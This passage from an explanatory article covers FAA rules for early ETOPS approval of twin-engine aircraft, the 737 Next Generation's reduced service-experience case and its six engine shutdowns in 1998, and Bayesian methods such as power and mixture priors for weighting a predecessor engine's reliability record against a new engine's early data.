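The FAA also dropped a requirement to fly at least 500 of the test flights with a worn engine. Boeing had reviewed nine problem reports from such flights in the original programmes and argued that variations in manufacturing and assembly explained them better than engine age. The FAA accepted the change on condition that engineers examined the test engines more thoroughly. Here Boeing was borrowing evidence about which tests were likely to find faults. That evidence applies to a new design more easily than a shutdown rate does, but the old conclusion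 could still be wrong for a new engine with different wear problems.

### The rule since 2007

The US rules now call this approach the Early ETOPS method. Paragraph K25.2.2(a) of the Code of Federal Regulations requires an applicant to identify the specific actions it has taken to prevent relevant problems found on its previously certificated aircraft. A problem is relevant if it affects one of the most important ETOPS systems and has caused, or could cause, an in-flight shutdown or a diversion. As in 1994, the applicant must cover problems with suppliers' systems and other manufacturers' aircraft only as far as the information is available, so it may miss a fault known only to a competitor.

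The current method uses shutdown rates as design objectives, which the applicant doesn't have to demonstrate in service before approval. The applicant must design the propulsion system to prevent shutdowns, and can show this by analysis, tests, service experience on other aircraft or another method the FAA accepts. If it uses analysis, the objective is the usual shutdown-rate limit for 180-minute approval, or the stricter limit for approval beyond 180 minutes.

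The engine must separately satisfy section 33.201 of the federal aviation regulations, which CustomsMobile's *Subpart G—Special Requirements* still listed in March 2026. The engine maker must address problems that caused shutdowns or other power losses in its relevant engine designs approved during the past ten years. A maker without adequate service data must show experience and knowledge of design practices that prevent such problems, equivalent to what it would have gained from service.

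The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) Eligibility for Turbine Engines* (2010) explains how the agency decides what more to ask of such a maker. The FAA considers the maker's experience of certifying engines for transport aircraft, its recent new engines, and its design practices and manuals. It may also ask for data more than ten years old. Trust in the maker's methods is weaker evidence than the list of actual failures it replaces. Even if a design manual covers every known mistake, the FAA still has to judge whether the engineers can apply it to a new engine.

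The current endurance test is also designed to reveal more about one engine than 3,000 ordinary cycles would. Engineers unbalance the engine's rotors to make it vibrate, and simulate three full-length diversions at maximum continuous thrust. The FAA assumes that fatigue damage in metal parts increases with vibration amplitude raised to the power 5.68, so a cycle at twice the usual amplitude would do about 51 times the usual damage. One engine can therefore represent many when testing for vibration damage, but the test does not account for mistakes by the many mechanics who will work on the fleet, such as leaving a shipping cap in an oil line.

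A derivative engine needs a new endurance test if its changes mean the original test no longer fully represents it. The FAA lists changes that could have this effect, including changes to the fan's diameter or mass, the number of turbine stages and the arrangement of the bearings. The list would cover both of General Electric's changes from the CF6-80A to the CF6-80C2, a larger fan and an extra turbine stage. The FAA is asking whether such changes alter how the engine vibrates, which is a narrower question than whether the two engines are equally reliable.

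An aircraft from an established family can also have new features, which have no earlier failures to list. The Department of Transportation's *Special Conditions* on operation without normal electrical power identify a novel or unusual feature in the Boeing 777-9's electrical and electronic systems. The Early ETOPS method requires applicants to test any technology that is new to them. If the 777-9's GE9X engine is a new type rather than a derivative, the FAA's guidance calls for the engine to have its own endurance test, regardless of the GE90's record.

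Some compressor blades in the Rolls-Royce Trent 1000, which powers some Boeing 787s, could vibrate damagingly at high thrust in certain conditions. If one engine stopped, the other might have to run in those conditions for a long diversion, so the first failure could make a second more likely. A good shutdown rate could easily conceal this fault. In April 2018 the FAA restricted the affected aircraft to 140 minutes from an airport. The closely related Trent 7000 powers the Airbus A330neo. Counting the Trent 1000's hours in the Trent 7000's favour would give credit for mostly ordinary cruising and very few long diversions, whereas a list of the Trent 1000's failures would direct engineers to the blades.

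## The 737 Next Generation: a reduced requirement tested in service

Boeing next sought early approval for the 737 Next Generation (737NG), a family of twin-engine aircraft comprising the 737-600, 737-700 and 737-800, all with CFM56-7 engines. The attempt combined lessons from earlier failures with a short service record. The FAA normally wanted 250,000 engine-hours of service experience but agreed to accept 15,000. The fleet completed those hours in April 1998 without an engine shutdown, then had six between May and July.

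The FAA described the 737NG case in the Federal Register in October 2003, when it amended the special conditions for the 777-300ER. Boeing was proposing a very similar approval process for that aircraft, and the 737NG showed how such a process had worked.

Boeing's original request, in 1994, was for the 737NG to have ETOPS approval from its first day in service, like the 777, but with less testing. The 777 had not yet flown passengers, and the FAA would not relax the requirement for 1,000 test flights. It never issued special conditions for the 737NG. Boeing carried out much of the 777 programme anyway. It reviewed earlier failures, ran the propulsion system through 3,000 cycles on the ground and set up the same kind of problem reporting. The FAA agreed that this work justified a reduction in service experience, under the allowance for compensating factors in its circular.

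### The case for 15,000 hours

For the 3,000-cycle test, engineers deliberately unbalanced the engine and simulated three 180-minute diversions. The auxiliary power unit, a small engine that can supply electricity in flight, also ran for more than 3,000 cycles, including some in hot and cold conditions. Southwest Airlines crews and mechanics took part in a 50-flight demonstration. Boeing made another 61 flights under ETOPS conditions, with three 180-minute diversions on one engine. The total was 111 flights, compared with 1,000 for each engine type on the 777.

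After 45 days in service, the aircraft also had a dispatch reliability (the share of departures that go ahead without a technical delay or cancellation) of 98.96%, better than any previous Boeing aircraft. Technical delays are common enough that even a young fleet gives a useful figure quickly, but that figure is weak evidence about engine shutdowns. An engine that shut down once every 10,000 hours would have twice the shutdown rate allowed for 120-minute approval but would hardly affect dispatch reliability.

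The FAA gave six reasons for accepting 15,000 hours, which the table lists with the kind of evidence behind each.

| The FAA's reason | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| The 777 had shown in service that design and testing could make an aircraft suitable for ETOPS from the start | Borrowed process |
| The 737NG and its engine derived from the 737-300, -400 and -500, which had exceptional reliability and 120-minute approval | Borrowed record |
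| Apart from the missing 1,000 flights, design and testing mirrored the 777's | Borrowed process |
| The 15,000 hours and the three single-engine diversions more than made up for the missing flights | New service experience and tests |
| The aircraft had performed satisfactorily in certification tests | New tests |
| Boeing had managed the 777's problems in service, and would track the 737NG's for 250,000 engine-hours | Borrowed confidence in Boeing, with new monitoring |

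Only one of the reasons relies on the reliability record of an earlier 737. The FAA did not state the older aircraft's shutdown rate or estimate how many of the 235,000 missing hours that record replaced. The record also came from extensive service, presumably after engineers had corrected many early faults. It was therefore better evidence of how the new engine would perform once mature than in its first year.

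Three of the reasons depend on the 777, so all three would be weaker if its low shutdown rates were partly due to luck or to its small fleet. The 777 evidence was also still incomplete. The 737NG entered service in December 1997, so a review that included its first 45 days must have run into 1998. The 777's GE90 engine did not reach its peak shutdown rate until July of that year.

The new tests were useful for finding faults, but they were too short to measure a shutdown rate. Two engines shut down during certification flights. The FAA attributed one shutdown to a faulty indication in the electronic engine control, which Boeing corrected with a simple software change, and the other to an inappropriate test condition. It did not regard either as a significant design problem. That may well have been right, but the "satisfactory" test record therefore depended on judgement about which failures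 mattered.

The size of the service record is a little uncertain. Boeing predicted that the fleet would make more than 20,000 flights by the time it reached 15,000 engine-hours. On a twin, 15,000 engine-hours is 7,500 hours of flying, so the average flight would last about 22 minutes. Boeing may have counted each engine's cycles separately, which would give a more plausible average of 45 minutes. Either way, the fleet was mostly making short flights, with little of the long cruising that matters in ETOPS.

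### Six shutdowns from three causes

The first shutdown came on 9 May 1998, before the FAA had finished assessing the aircraft. The fleet had passed 15,000 hours in April, so the FAA could have granted approval at most a few weeks earlier. By then the fleet had flown about 30,000 engine-hours.

A second shutdown in May raised the rate above the 120-minute limit of 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours. Three more followed in June and one in July. In the table below, the shutdown counts, the peak and final rates, and the hours for April, 9 May and approval come from the Federal Register. The other figures are calculated from those.

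| Date | Total shutdowns | Total engine-hours | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1998 | 0 | 15,000 | 0 |
| 9 May 1998 | 1 | About 30,000 | 0.033 |
| End of May 1998 | 2 | Fewer than 40,000 | Above 0.05 |
| End of June 1998 | 5 | About 59,000 | 0.085 |
| Approval, about December 1998 | 6 | More than 300,000 | 0.020 |

The shutdown-free record in April was not strong evidence, because an engine with a shutdown rate exactly at the 120-minute limit would produce the same record nearly half the time. Doubling the requirement to 30,000 hours would have reduced that chance only to 22%, and in this case the first shutdown would have occurred at about the time the requirement was met.

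The first five shutdowns all came after the fleet had reached 30,000 hours. If each had been equally likely to occur at any point in the first 59,000 hours, there would have been only about a 3% chance of this. Chance may still explain part of the pattern, especially since June was the worst month. But some of the faults may have needed time to develop, in which case the first 15,000 hours provided even less evidence than the constant-rate calculation implies.

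The peak rate alone does not prove that the engine was worse than the 120-minute standard, because an engine exactly at that limit would have five or more shutdowns in 59,000 hours about 17% of the time. The causes strengthened the case. Six shutdowns came from three root causes, so at least three repeated a problem that had already stopped an engine. The FAA did not identify the causes in its review, so it is unclear whether they were in parts that had changed from the older 737 engine.

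Boeing and the engine's manufacturer, CFMI, worked on each problem as it appeared. According to the FAA, the fleet was accumulating hours so fast that new reportable events occurred before the companies could correct the known problems. The FAA put off its decision until the companies had the problems under control.

The same rapid growth then brought the average down. Six shutdowns in 300,000 hours give exactly the final rate of 0.020 per 1,000 hours, so the fleet apparently had no more shutdowns between July and approval. It must have flown roughly 200,000 engine-hours in that time. If the true rate were 0.02, the chance of no shutdowns in that many hours would be only about 2%. This is good evidence that the corrections worked and that the engine the FAA approved was more reliable than its average rate suggested.

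The reduced requirement saved Boeing no time. The FAA approved the 737NG for 120 minutes about a year after it entered service, when the fleet had already passed the usual 250,000 hours.

### What the FAA concluded

The FAA concluded that the missing 1,000 test flights would probably not have helped. It could not have expected one test programme to find problems that had stayed hidden for nearly 30,000 hours on many aircraft. A more thorough inspection of the test engine might have helped. The FAA thought it would have on the 777, but did not report a similar review for the 737NG.

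The FAA concluded more generally that significant failures during certification can show that a design is not ready for ETOPS, but that the absence of such failures does not assure that it is. The agency had accepted the 737NG's satisfactory test performance as a reason to require fewer hours, so this conclusion weakens part of its earlier case.

The remaining uncertainty had to be managed after approval by tracking problems. The FAA acknowledged that it could not be certain an aircraft approved early would be as mature as one with a full service record. But it thought the five elements of the 777 special conditions, together with its normal oversight, made up for the difference.

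The 737NG also showed that problems are harder to track when a fleet grows faster. From the end of June until approval, the fleet averaged about 44,000 engine-hours a month. The 777s with Pratt & Whitney engines had averaged about 9,000 a month in the year before their peak shutdown rate. A hypothetical fault that causes 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours and takes three months to correct would cause about one shutdown in the slower fleet before the correction, and between six and seven in the faster fleet.

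Each flight is equally risky in both fleets, but the larger fleet makes more flights before the correction. The sixth reason for reducing the requirement did not include this difference. Boeing's success in managing a small 777 fleet was weaker evidence that it could manage a much larger 737 fleet. The FAA suggested that manufacturers expecting such rapid growth might find it cheaper to accumulate the usual service experience than to meet the early ETOPS requirements.

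### Would an earlier approval have been safe?

The FAA also argued that it could have kept long flights safe even if it had approved the 737NG before the first shutdown, because Boeing's reporting system identified the problems quickly enough. The FAA could have issued an *airworthiness directive*, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. The directive could have required airlines to install a correction before making more ETOPS flights, or withdrawn the approval.

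The first option requires a correction to install, and in May and June 1998 corrections were not keeping up with failures. For at least some of the faults, the FAA would probably have had to withdraw or restrict the approval instead. In its 2007 final rule, the FAA confirmed that it could also act when several causes together produced an unacceptably high shutdown rate, even if no single cause was unsafe.

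The FAA would still have had to decide when the evidence was strong enough. At the end of May there had been two shutdowns in fewer than 40,000 hours. Even an engine with a true rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours has nearly a one-in-five chance of at least two shutdowns in 40,000 hours, so a regulator might reasonably have waited. By the end of June there had been five shutdowns in 59,000 hours, and the chance of that with such an engine is less than 1%. The FAA could have acted in May as a precaution, but waiting for clear statistical evidence would have let long flights continue for another month.

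A rough calculation shows how dangerous that delay could have been. Between 9 May and the end of June, the fleet had four more shutdowns in about 29,000 engine-hours, or 0.14 per 1,000. At that rate, and with two-hour diversions, the formula from the 1985 circular puts the chance of losing both engines at about 8 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, eight times the limit. If all the fleet's 14,500 flying hours in that period had been two hours from an airport, the chance of at least one double loss would have been about 1 in 900. If only a twentieth had been, which is more realistic for a fleet making mostly short flights, the chance would have been about 1 in 18,000.

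This supports the FAA's view if the two engines fail independently. The calculation leaves out faults and maintenance mistakes that could stop both engines on the same flight. Repeated shutdowns from the same root causes make that omission more serious, because both engines can have the same defective part. Problem tracking is also less useful against such a fault, because the first report might be of both engines failing.

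So the FAA could probably have kept the risk low, but mainly by stopping the long flights. An airline that had scheduled ocean crossings would have lost them at short notice. The FAA's argument also remains untested, because the shutdowns began before it granted approval and it never had to withdraw an approval.

### The 15,000 hours in today's rule

A requirement of 15,000 engine-hours later became part of the permanent rules. Paragraph K25.2.3 of the Code of Federal Regulations calls this the combined service experience and Early ETOPS method. An applicant must meet three conditions:

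- The world fleet of the candidate airframe-engine combination must have at least 15,000 engine-hours.
- The applicant must meet all the Early ETOPS requirements except the airplane demonstration, the programme of long flights and diversions that replaced the 777's 1,000 flights.
- It must make the flight test required under the ordinary service experience method, which checks that the crew can complete a diversion with one engine out and other serious failures.

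The figure very probably came from the 737NG. Boeing had proposed the same number in exchange for omitting the same test, and the FAA had accepted it under the same provision for compensating factors. The FAA published its proposal for the combined method in November 2003, less than a month after its review of the 737NG appeared in the Federal Register. It explained that it had already accepted "in principle" trading limited service experience for the demonstration test. The FAA did not name the 737NG in that explanation, so the link is an inference.

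The FAA also did not derive the 15,000-hour figure from a target for confidence or shutdown rate. It reasoned that the Early ETOPS method already allowed approval with no service experience, so a minimum amount would be adequate if the applicant met the other requirements. The same reasoning could support 5,000 or 50,000 hours. The 2007 final rule's summary of the three approval methods simply describes the 15,000 hours as a substitute for the "rigorous" demonstration test.

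The 15,000 engine-hours are a reasonable substitute for that test in some ways, because they are nearly four times what 1,000 two-hour flights would produce and come from several aircraft flown and maintained by ordinary crews and mechanics. But a fleet can accumulate all of them on short routes, which are unlikely to reveal a fault that appears only when trapped water freezes after several hours at altitude. One diversion test may not reveal it either.

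The FAA noticed that the advisory group's draft of the combined method had no standard for deciding whether the aircraft was reliable enough, so the agency carried over the 777's comparison with aircraft that already had ETOPS approval. It also added the diversion flight test and the testing of new technology.

K25.2.3 itself sets no maximum shutdown rate for the 15,000 hours. A maximum would be hard to apply to so short a record, because a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.067 per 1,000 hours, above even the 120-minute limit. An engine with a true rate of 0.02 would have a 26% chance of failing such a test. Without a maximum, the hours mainly give faults a chance to appear, and the 737NG's faults appeared too late. Its fleet would have met the hours requirement in April 1998, just before the shutdowns began.

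The current rule also allows longer diversion times than the FAA had agreed to for the 737NG, for which Boeing was seeking 120-minute approval. K25.2.3 sets no upper limit on diversion time, so an applicant that meets the corresponding design requirements can use it for 180 minutes or longer. In return, some of those requirements are stricter than they were in the 1990s, notably the full teardown after the engine's endurance test.

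In its 2003 proposal, the FAA suggested that the combined method could suit an already certified engine on a new aircraft. The 15,000 engine hours would still have to come from the new combination of engine and aircraft, not from the engine's earlier aircraft. The FAA also said that a manufacturer with no previous transport aircraft could not use the Early ETOPS method, because it would have no past failures to review. The combined method requires the same review, so it also depends on the manufacturer's history.

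That history does not have to include a reliable predecessor. In the 1990s the FAA cited the exceptional record of the older 737s as a reason for accepting 15,000 hours, but K25.2.3 has no equivalent condition. An established manufacturer can use the method, with the same 15,000-hour minimum, for a derivative of a proven aircraft or for an entirely new one.

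## Weighting one predecessor's record

When the FAA agreed to accept 15,000 engine-hours for the 737 Next Generation, it cited the older 737s' record without stating how much weight it gave that record. Statisticians have several methods for calculating such a weight. Most come from medicine, where researchers often want to count patients from an earlier trial, but the same arithmetic works for any record of failures and exposure. *Dual‐Criterion Approach Incorporating Historical Information to Seek Accelerated Approval*, for example, borrows survival data from earlier trials using only the number of events and the total exposure time.

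The example below reuses the first section's invented predecessor engine, which had 10 shutdowns in 1,000,000 engine-hours, half the 180-minute limit. Its derivative's early record is either no shutdowns in 15,000 engine-hours or five in 59,000. The second is roughly the 737NG's record at its worst, a rate of 0.085 per 1,000 engine-hours.

### Adding failures to failures and hours to hours

If shutdowns occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the number in t hours follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of x shutdowns is e^(−λt)(λt)^x / x!. As a function of the unknown λ, this probability is called the likelihood, and it is proportional to λ^x e^(−λt).

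A convenient prior for λ is the gamma distribution. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ), where a is the "shape" and b is a number of hours, and its mean is a/b. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which gives

λ^(a+x−1) e^(−(b+t)λ).

The posterior is another gamma distribution, with the x new failures added to the shape a and the t new hours added to b. Its mean is (a + x)/(b + t).

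An assessor who knows almost nothing can start with a shape of 0.5 and no hours. Adding the predecessor's record gives Gamma(10.5, 1,000,000), with a mean of 0.0105 per 1,000 hours. The starting shape hardly affects that result, but it has a large effect when the record contains few failures. After 15,000 clean hours and no borrowing, a shape of 0.5 gives a 56% probability that the true rate is 0.02 per 1,000 hours or lower. The observer in the first section, who treated every rate as equally plausible, reached only 26% because that assumption corresponds to a shape of 1, which puts less probability on rates near zero.

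### Counting a fraction of the old record

Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced the *power prior* in 2000. As *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) describes it, the assessor raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by the starting prior. This power is the borrowing weight, w. For the predecessor engine, the likelihood λ^10 e^(−1,000,000λ) becomes

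λ^(10w) e^(−1,000,000wλ),

which is the likelihood of 10w shutdowns in 1,000,000w hours. The power prior therefore counts a fraction w of the old failures and the same fraction of the old hours. With x shutdowns in t hours on the new engine, the posterior mean is

(0.5 + 10w + x) / (1,000,000w + t).

The weight sets how many hours of new experience the old record counts as. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) gives the prior's effective sample size as approximately w times the size of the old dataset. With w = 0.1, the predecessor's million hours count as much as 100,000 hours with one shutdown on the derivative. With w = 0.015, they count as much as the derivative's own 15,000 hours, and with w = 1, they count 67 times as much.

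For each early record, the table shows the posterior mean rate per 1,000 engine-hours and the probability that the true rate is within the 180-minute limit of 0.02.

| Weight w | Mean after no shutdowns in 15,000 hours | Probability of 0.02 or less | Mean after five shutdowns in 59,000 hours | Probability of 0.02 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 99% | 0.015 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 80% | 0.041 | 7% |
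| 0.01 | 0.024 | 62% | 0.081 | 0.6% |
| 0 | 0.033 | 56% | 0.093 | 0.3% |

If the predecessor's record gets full weight, an assessor would be 92% confident that the derivative meets the limit even while its own fleet was having shutdowns at more than four times that limit. The estimate would not exceed 0.02 until the fleet had 11 shutdowns in its 59,000 hours, a rate of 0.19 per 1,000 hours. After the clean record, the same 15,000 hours give between 56% and 99% confidence, depending on w.

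### When the old and new records disagree

If the new engine behaved as the predecessor's record suggests, it would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of five or more shutdowns in 59,000 hours. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, uses the term *prior-data conflict* for new data that are notably inconsistent with the prior. A fixed w doesn't protect against such a conflict, because the assessor counts the same fraction of the old record however the new engine performs. The draft calls this static discounting. In dynamic discounting, the amount borrowed falls as the two records diverge.

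One dynamic method is the *robust mixture prior* of Schmidli and colleagues. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes it as a weighted average of a prior from the old data and a vague prior, where the vague prior's weight is the probability that the old and new data conflict. For the engine, an assessor might put 90% of the weight on Gamma(10.5, 1,000,000), the predecessor's full record, and 10% on Gamma(1, 20,000), which has a mean of 0.05 per 1,000 hours and allows a wide range of rates.

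The new record then changes these weights. Let P₁ be the probability of the new record if the predecessor's distribution applies, and P₂ its probability under the vague one. The weight on the predecessor becomes

0.9P₁ / (0.9P₁ + 0.1P₂).

For 15,000 hours without a shutdown, P₁ is 0.86 and P₂ is 0.57, so the weight rises slightly to 0.93. For five shutdowns in 59,000 hours, P₁ is 0.0007 and P₂ is 0.059, so the weight falls to 0.10.

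The table applies the same prior to the 737NG's shutdown counts, with rounded hours.

| New engine's record | Weight on the predecessor | Mean rate per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.90 | 0.014 |
| 0 shutdowns in 15,000 hours | 0.93 | 0.012 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 0.89 | 0.014 |
| 2 in 40,000 | 0.78 | 0.020 |
| 5 in 59,000 | 0.10 | 0.070 |
| 6 in 300,000 | 0.93 | 0.013 |

The clean record increased the weight on the predecessor just before the shutdowns began. A record this short can show that the prior is wrong only if it includes failures, and even two shutdowns in 40,000 hours leave most of the weight on the predecessor. The return to 0.93 in the last row is also less reassuring than it looks, because the calculation assumes a constant rate, whereas engineers corrected the 737NG's faults along the way.

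Choosing a vaguer prior can increase the weight on the predecessor's record, even though it might seem more cautious. Suppose the assessor replaces Gamma(1, 20,000) with the vaguer Gamma(1, 1,000), whose mean is one shutdown per 1,000 hours. After the five shutdowns, the weight on the predecessor would be 0.30 instead of 0.10. The vaguer prior spreads its probability over very high rates, which makes five shutdowns less probable under it, so the predecessor's distribution gets more weight.

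### How different the two engines could be

*Commensurate priors* give each engine its own rate and link the two rates. For example, an assessor could assume that the logarithm of the new rate follows a normal distribution centred on the logarithm of the old one, with a standard deviation σ. A small σ means the engines probably have similar rates, and a large σ makes the old record nearly irrelevant. In the usual version the assessor also gives σ a prior, so that a large difference between the records reduces the borrowing. The FDA notes that a main difficulty is deciding how fast the borrowing should fall.

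If σ stays fixed, it translates roughly into a value of w. The logarithm of a rate estimated from x₀ failures has a variance of about 1/x₀, and the possible difference between the engines adds σ². The old record is then worth about as much as a record of the new engine with 1/(1/x₀ + σ²) failures, which gives

w ≈ 1 / (1 + x₀σ²).

*ANPP* (2024) reports that in 2006 Chen and Ibrahim derived a formal relationship between the weight and the variance in a hierarchical model.

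If an assessor is 95% sure that the new rate is within a factor of two of the old one, σ is about 0.35. With 10 shutdowns in the old record, w is about 0.44. It falls to 0.13 if the factor is five and to 0.07 if it is ten.

The formula also shows why one value of w cannot suit every predecessor. If the old fleet had 100 shutdowns in ten million hours, a factor of two would give a w of only 0.07. The old record would be ten times as long but would count as 7.4 shutdowns instead of 4.4, and it would never count as more than eight however long it grew. This illustrates Littlewood and Strigini's point that more data on an old design cannot remove the doubt about whether the new one resembles it.

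### Letting the new data choose the weight

Some methods calculate w from the data. Empirical Bayes methods, which *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) reviews briefly, typically choose the weight that makes the new record most probable. In the engine example, this gives w = 1 after the 15,000 clean hours and about 0.008 after the five shutdowns. The clean record is very weak evidence for counting all of the old record rather than a tenth of it, because it would have been 86% probable with w = 1 and 81% probable with w = 0.1.

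The *normalized power prior* instead treats w as unknown and gives it a prior. *BayesPPDSurv* (2024), which describes software for planning trials, says this lets an analyst represent uncertainty about how much to discount. The method avoids jumping to full weight after a short clean record, but it behaves oddly with long ones. *ANPP* cites a proof that the posterior for w converges to zero if the old and new data differ at all. Even when large records agree, the method keeps discounting them, as the title of *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) indicates.

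This would do little harm if the derivative had a long record, because the assessor would no longer need the predecessor. The assessor needs the predecessor most when the new record is short, which is also when the data provide the least information about w. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter* concludes that choosing w from the data only partially solves the problem, and says the question has been open since Ibrahim and Chen introduced the method.

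Analysts face the same problem with the weights in a mixture prior. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* explains that these weights represent prior belief in principle, but in practice analysts often choose them to keep error rates acceptable. *Application of Bayesian methods to accelerate rare disease drug development* puts 50% on the vague part of a prior for a placebo group, both because the patients in the earlier and later trials differed considerably and to limit false positives. If the engine example had started with 50% on the predecessor, the five shutdowns would have left 1% there instead of 10%.

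### What borrowing does to the error rates

In a drug trial, a *type I error* is concluding that an ineffective drug works, and *power* is the chance of recognising that an effective drug works. For an engine, a type I error is passing a bad one, and power is the chance of passing a good one.

Suppose a regulator passes an engine if its posterior mean rate is 0.02 or less after 50,000 hours of its own operation. The table compares several priors for a bad engine, with a true rate of 0.04, and a good engine, with a true rate of 0.01.

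| Prior | Most shutdowns that still pass | Chance that a bad engine passes | Chance that a good engine fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0 | 14% | 39% |
| w = 0.1 | 1 | 41% | 9% |
| w = 0.2 | 2 | 68% | 1% |
| w = 0.5 | 5 | 98% | Under 0.1% |
| w = 1 | 10 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
| 90/10 mixture | 2 | 68% | 1% |

The mixture gives the same decisions here as a fixed weight of 0.2. It protects best when the new engine's data conflict strongly with the predecessor's record, but an engine whose shutdown rate is twice the limit often has too few shutdowns in 50,000 hours to produce such a conflict.

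The table also illustrates a serious objection to borrowing. Once the number of hours is fixed, a prior affects the decision only by setting how many shutdowns an engine can have and still pass. If the regulator requires that a bad engine pass no more than 14% of the time, that maximum is zero however good the predecessor was, so borrowing gains nothing. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* cites a similar warning from Cuffe about medical trials. If type I error is strictly controlled, allowing for possible conflict, borrowing may not increase power and may even reduce it.

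Viele replies in *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?* that this depends on what the error limit is meant to control. He argues that borrowing data for a trial's control group can be the better choice if the aim is fewer false positive conclusions. The type I error rate is the share of bad products that pass, but a regulator may care more about the share of passed products that are bad. With w = 0.2, about 7% of the engines that passed would be bad if one candidate in ten were bad, and about 41% if half were. A predecessor's record can help show which of these rates is more likely among the candidates.

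The reply is convincing only if the two designs are similar enough for the predecessor's record to support it. A regulator can guard against misjudging that similarity by limiting the worst case. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* describes how to choose a mixture weight that caps the maximum type I error across all possible response rates in the current control group.

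### The FDA's guidance

The FDA covers borrowing from earlier versions of a product in more statistical detail than the FAA did for engines. Its *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) observes that devices usually work by physical means, have local effects and develop in small steps, so results from previous generations can sometimes predict these effects when the modifications are minor. Engineers should be satisfied that differences in design or manufacturing will not significantly change the expected performance. The guidance does not define "minor", but it says analysts can rarely treat patients from a previous study as interchangeable with those in the current one, so giving the earlier data full weight would rarely be appropriate.

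The FDA also suggests two ways to recognise a prior that is too informative. The first is to check whether the amount borrowed is larger than the new study. If so, the prior may need to change. If borrowed hours are counted simply as w times the old hours, they would exceed a new fleet's 15,000 hours at any w above 0.015.

The guidance itself uses the reduction in the estimate's variance to calculate the amount borrowed, which can give a very different figure. With w = 0.1 and 15,000 clean hours, its formula gives about 279,000 borrowed hours instead of 100,000. The figure is higher because the old record lowers the estimated rate as well as adding hours, and a lower rate has a smaller variance. Anyone who reports borrowed hours should therefore say how they calculated them.

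The other check is that the probability of the claim being true before any new data arrive should be below the level required for success. At full weight, the predecessor alone gives a 99% probability that the new rate is within 0.02, so an applicant who needed 95% would have succeeded before the first flight. The 90/10 mixture starts at 93%, which would pass the FDA's check. The clean 15,000 hours raise it to 96%, so the new fleet would have supplied very little of the final confidence.

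The FDA recommends a minimum amount of data from the new trial, so that analysts can check that the prior was appropriate. The FAA's requirement that the candidate airplane supply a significant portion of the service experience has much the same purpose. Sponsors should also include unfavourable earlier studies and agree the prior with the agency before the trial begins.

The 2026 draft applies to drugs and biological products. One of its examples is Rebyota, which the agency approved in 2022 to prevent repeated *C. difficile* infections. The main analysis of the final trial formally included data from an earlier trial of the same product, so the researchers were borrowing between studies rather than between product versions.

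Borrowing adult results for a study in children more closely resembles borrowing a predecessor's record for a derivative engine. The FDA warns that, without discounting, the adult results would already meet the usual criteria for success and would often outweigh the children's results, whatever those were. It prefers a prior centred on a benefit similar to that in adults, but with more uncertainty.

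In 2010 the agency asked for type I and type II error rates but might accept a higher type I error rate when the prior information was good. In the 2026 draft, it recommends against using type I error to measure how much a prior borrows, because that calculation assumes the drug has no effect, which is inconsistent with a prior under which the drug probably works. For trials that do not have to meet a type I error limit, the agency suggests measures such as the proportion of positive conclusions that would be correct, calculated under a range of priors that includes pessimistic ones.

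Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that the draft permits sponsors to use these methods but also requires them to justify their priors and success criteria and show in advance how the design would perform.

### Is the weight arbitrary?

Sander Greenland, an emeritus professor of epidemiology and statistics, worries that the FDA may be giving researchers a chance to massage their data towards a preferred result. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) quotes one of his slides: "Bayesian statistics is wonderful, until other people start doing it." The engine example is open to similar massaging, since an applicant with 15,000 clean hours who needs 95% confidence in a rate of 0.02 or less can get it by choosing any w above about 0.43.

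Ignoring the old record sets w = 0 and pooling the two records sets w = 1, so an analyst who does either has still chosen a weight. An explicit w at least gives critics a number to dispute, whereas the FAA left its weight for the older 737s unstated. A weight of 0.43 means counting the predecessor's record as 430,000 hours on the new engine. By the rough formula above, it also implies about 95% confidence that the two rates are within a factor of two. Engineers who know what changed between the designs can judge whether that is reasonable.

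The applicant can also fix w before the new fleet flies and report the results for other weights. The FDA recommends this sensitivity analysis and says it can also help to choose the borrowing method before anyone knows the results of the trials to be borrowed. Choosing the method that early is seldom possible with engines, because a manufacturer usually proposes a predecessor after its record has turned out well.

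These measures make it harder to manipulate w, but they do not show which value is right. *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995) points out that assessors usually have a lot of information about a few products, whereas estimating how much similar products differ requires records of many products. The 2010 guidance likewise warns that a new study and a single previous study may together reveal little about how much results vary between studies.

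## Pooling the records of many variants

When an engine family has several variants in service, their records show how much reliability varies between versions, which a single predecessor's record cannot show. If six versions of an engine have had similar shutdown rates, a seventh probably will too, but if their rates have varied tenfold, the family average is a poor guide to the next version.

In an invented example, an older variant has had 30 shutdowns in 2,000,000 engine-hours, or 0.0150 per 1,000 hours, and a newer one has had three in 60,000, or 0.050. An analyst who gives each variant a separate rate, which amounts to a borrowing weight of zero, must conclude from three events that the newer variant's rate is two and a half times the 180-minute limit. An analyst who assumes a common rate, which amounts to a weight of one, adds the two records together and gets 0.0160 for both. The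 newer variant's record then has almost no effect on the estimate, since the common rate would still be 0.0146 if the newer variant had never had a shutdown.

A *hierarchical model* lies between the two. It assumes that each variant has its own failure rate, drawn from a distribution common to the whole family. The analyst estimates that distribution from the family's records and uses it as the prior for each variant.

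### A false trend from a common rate

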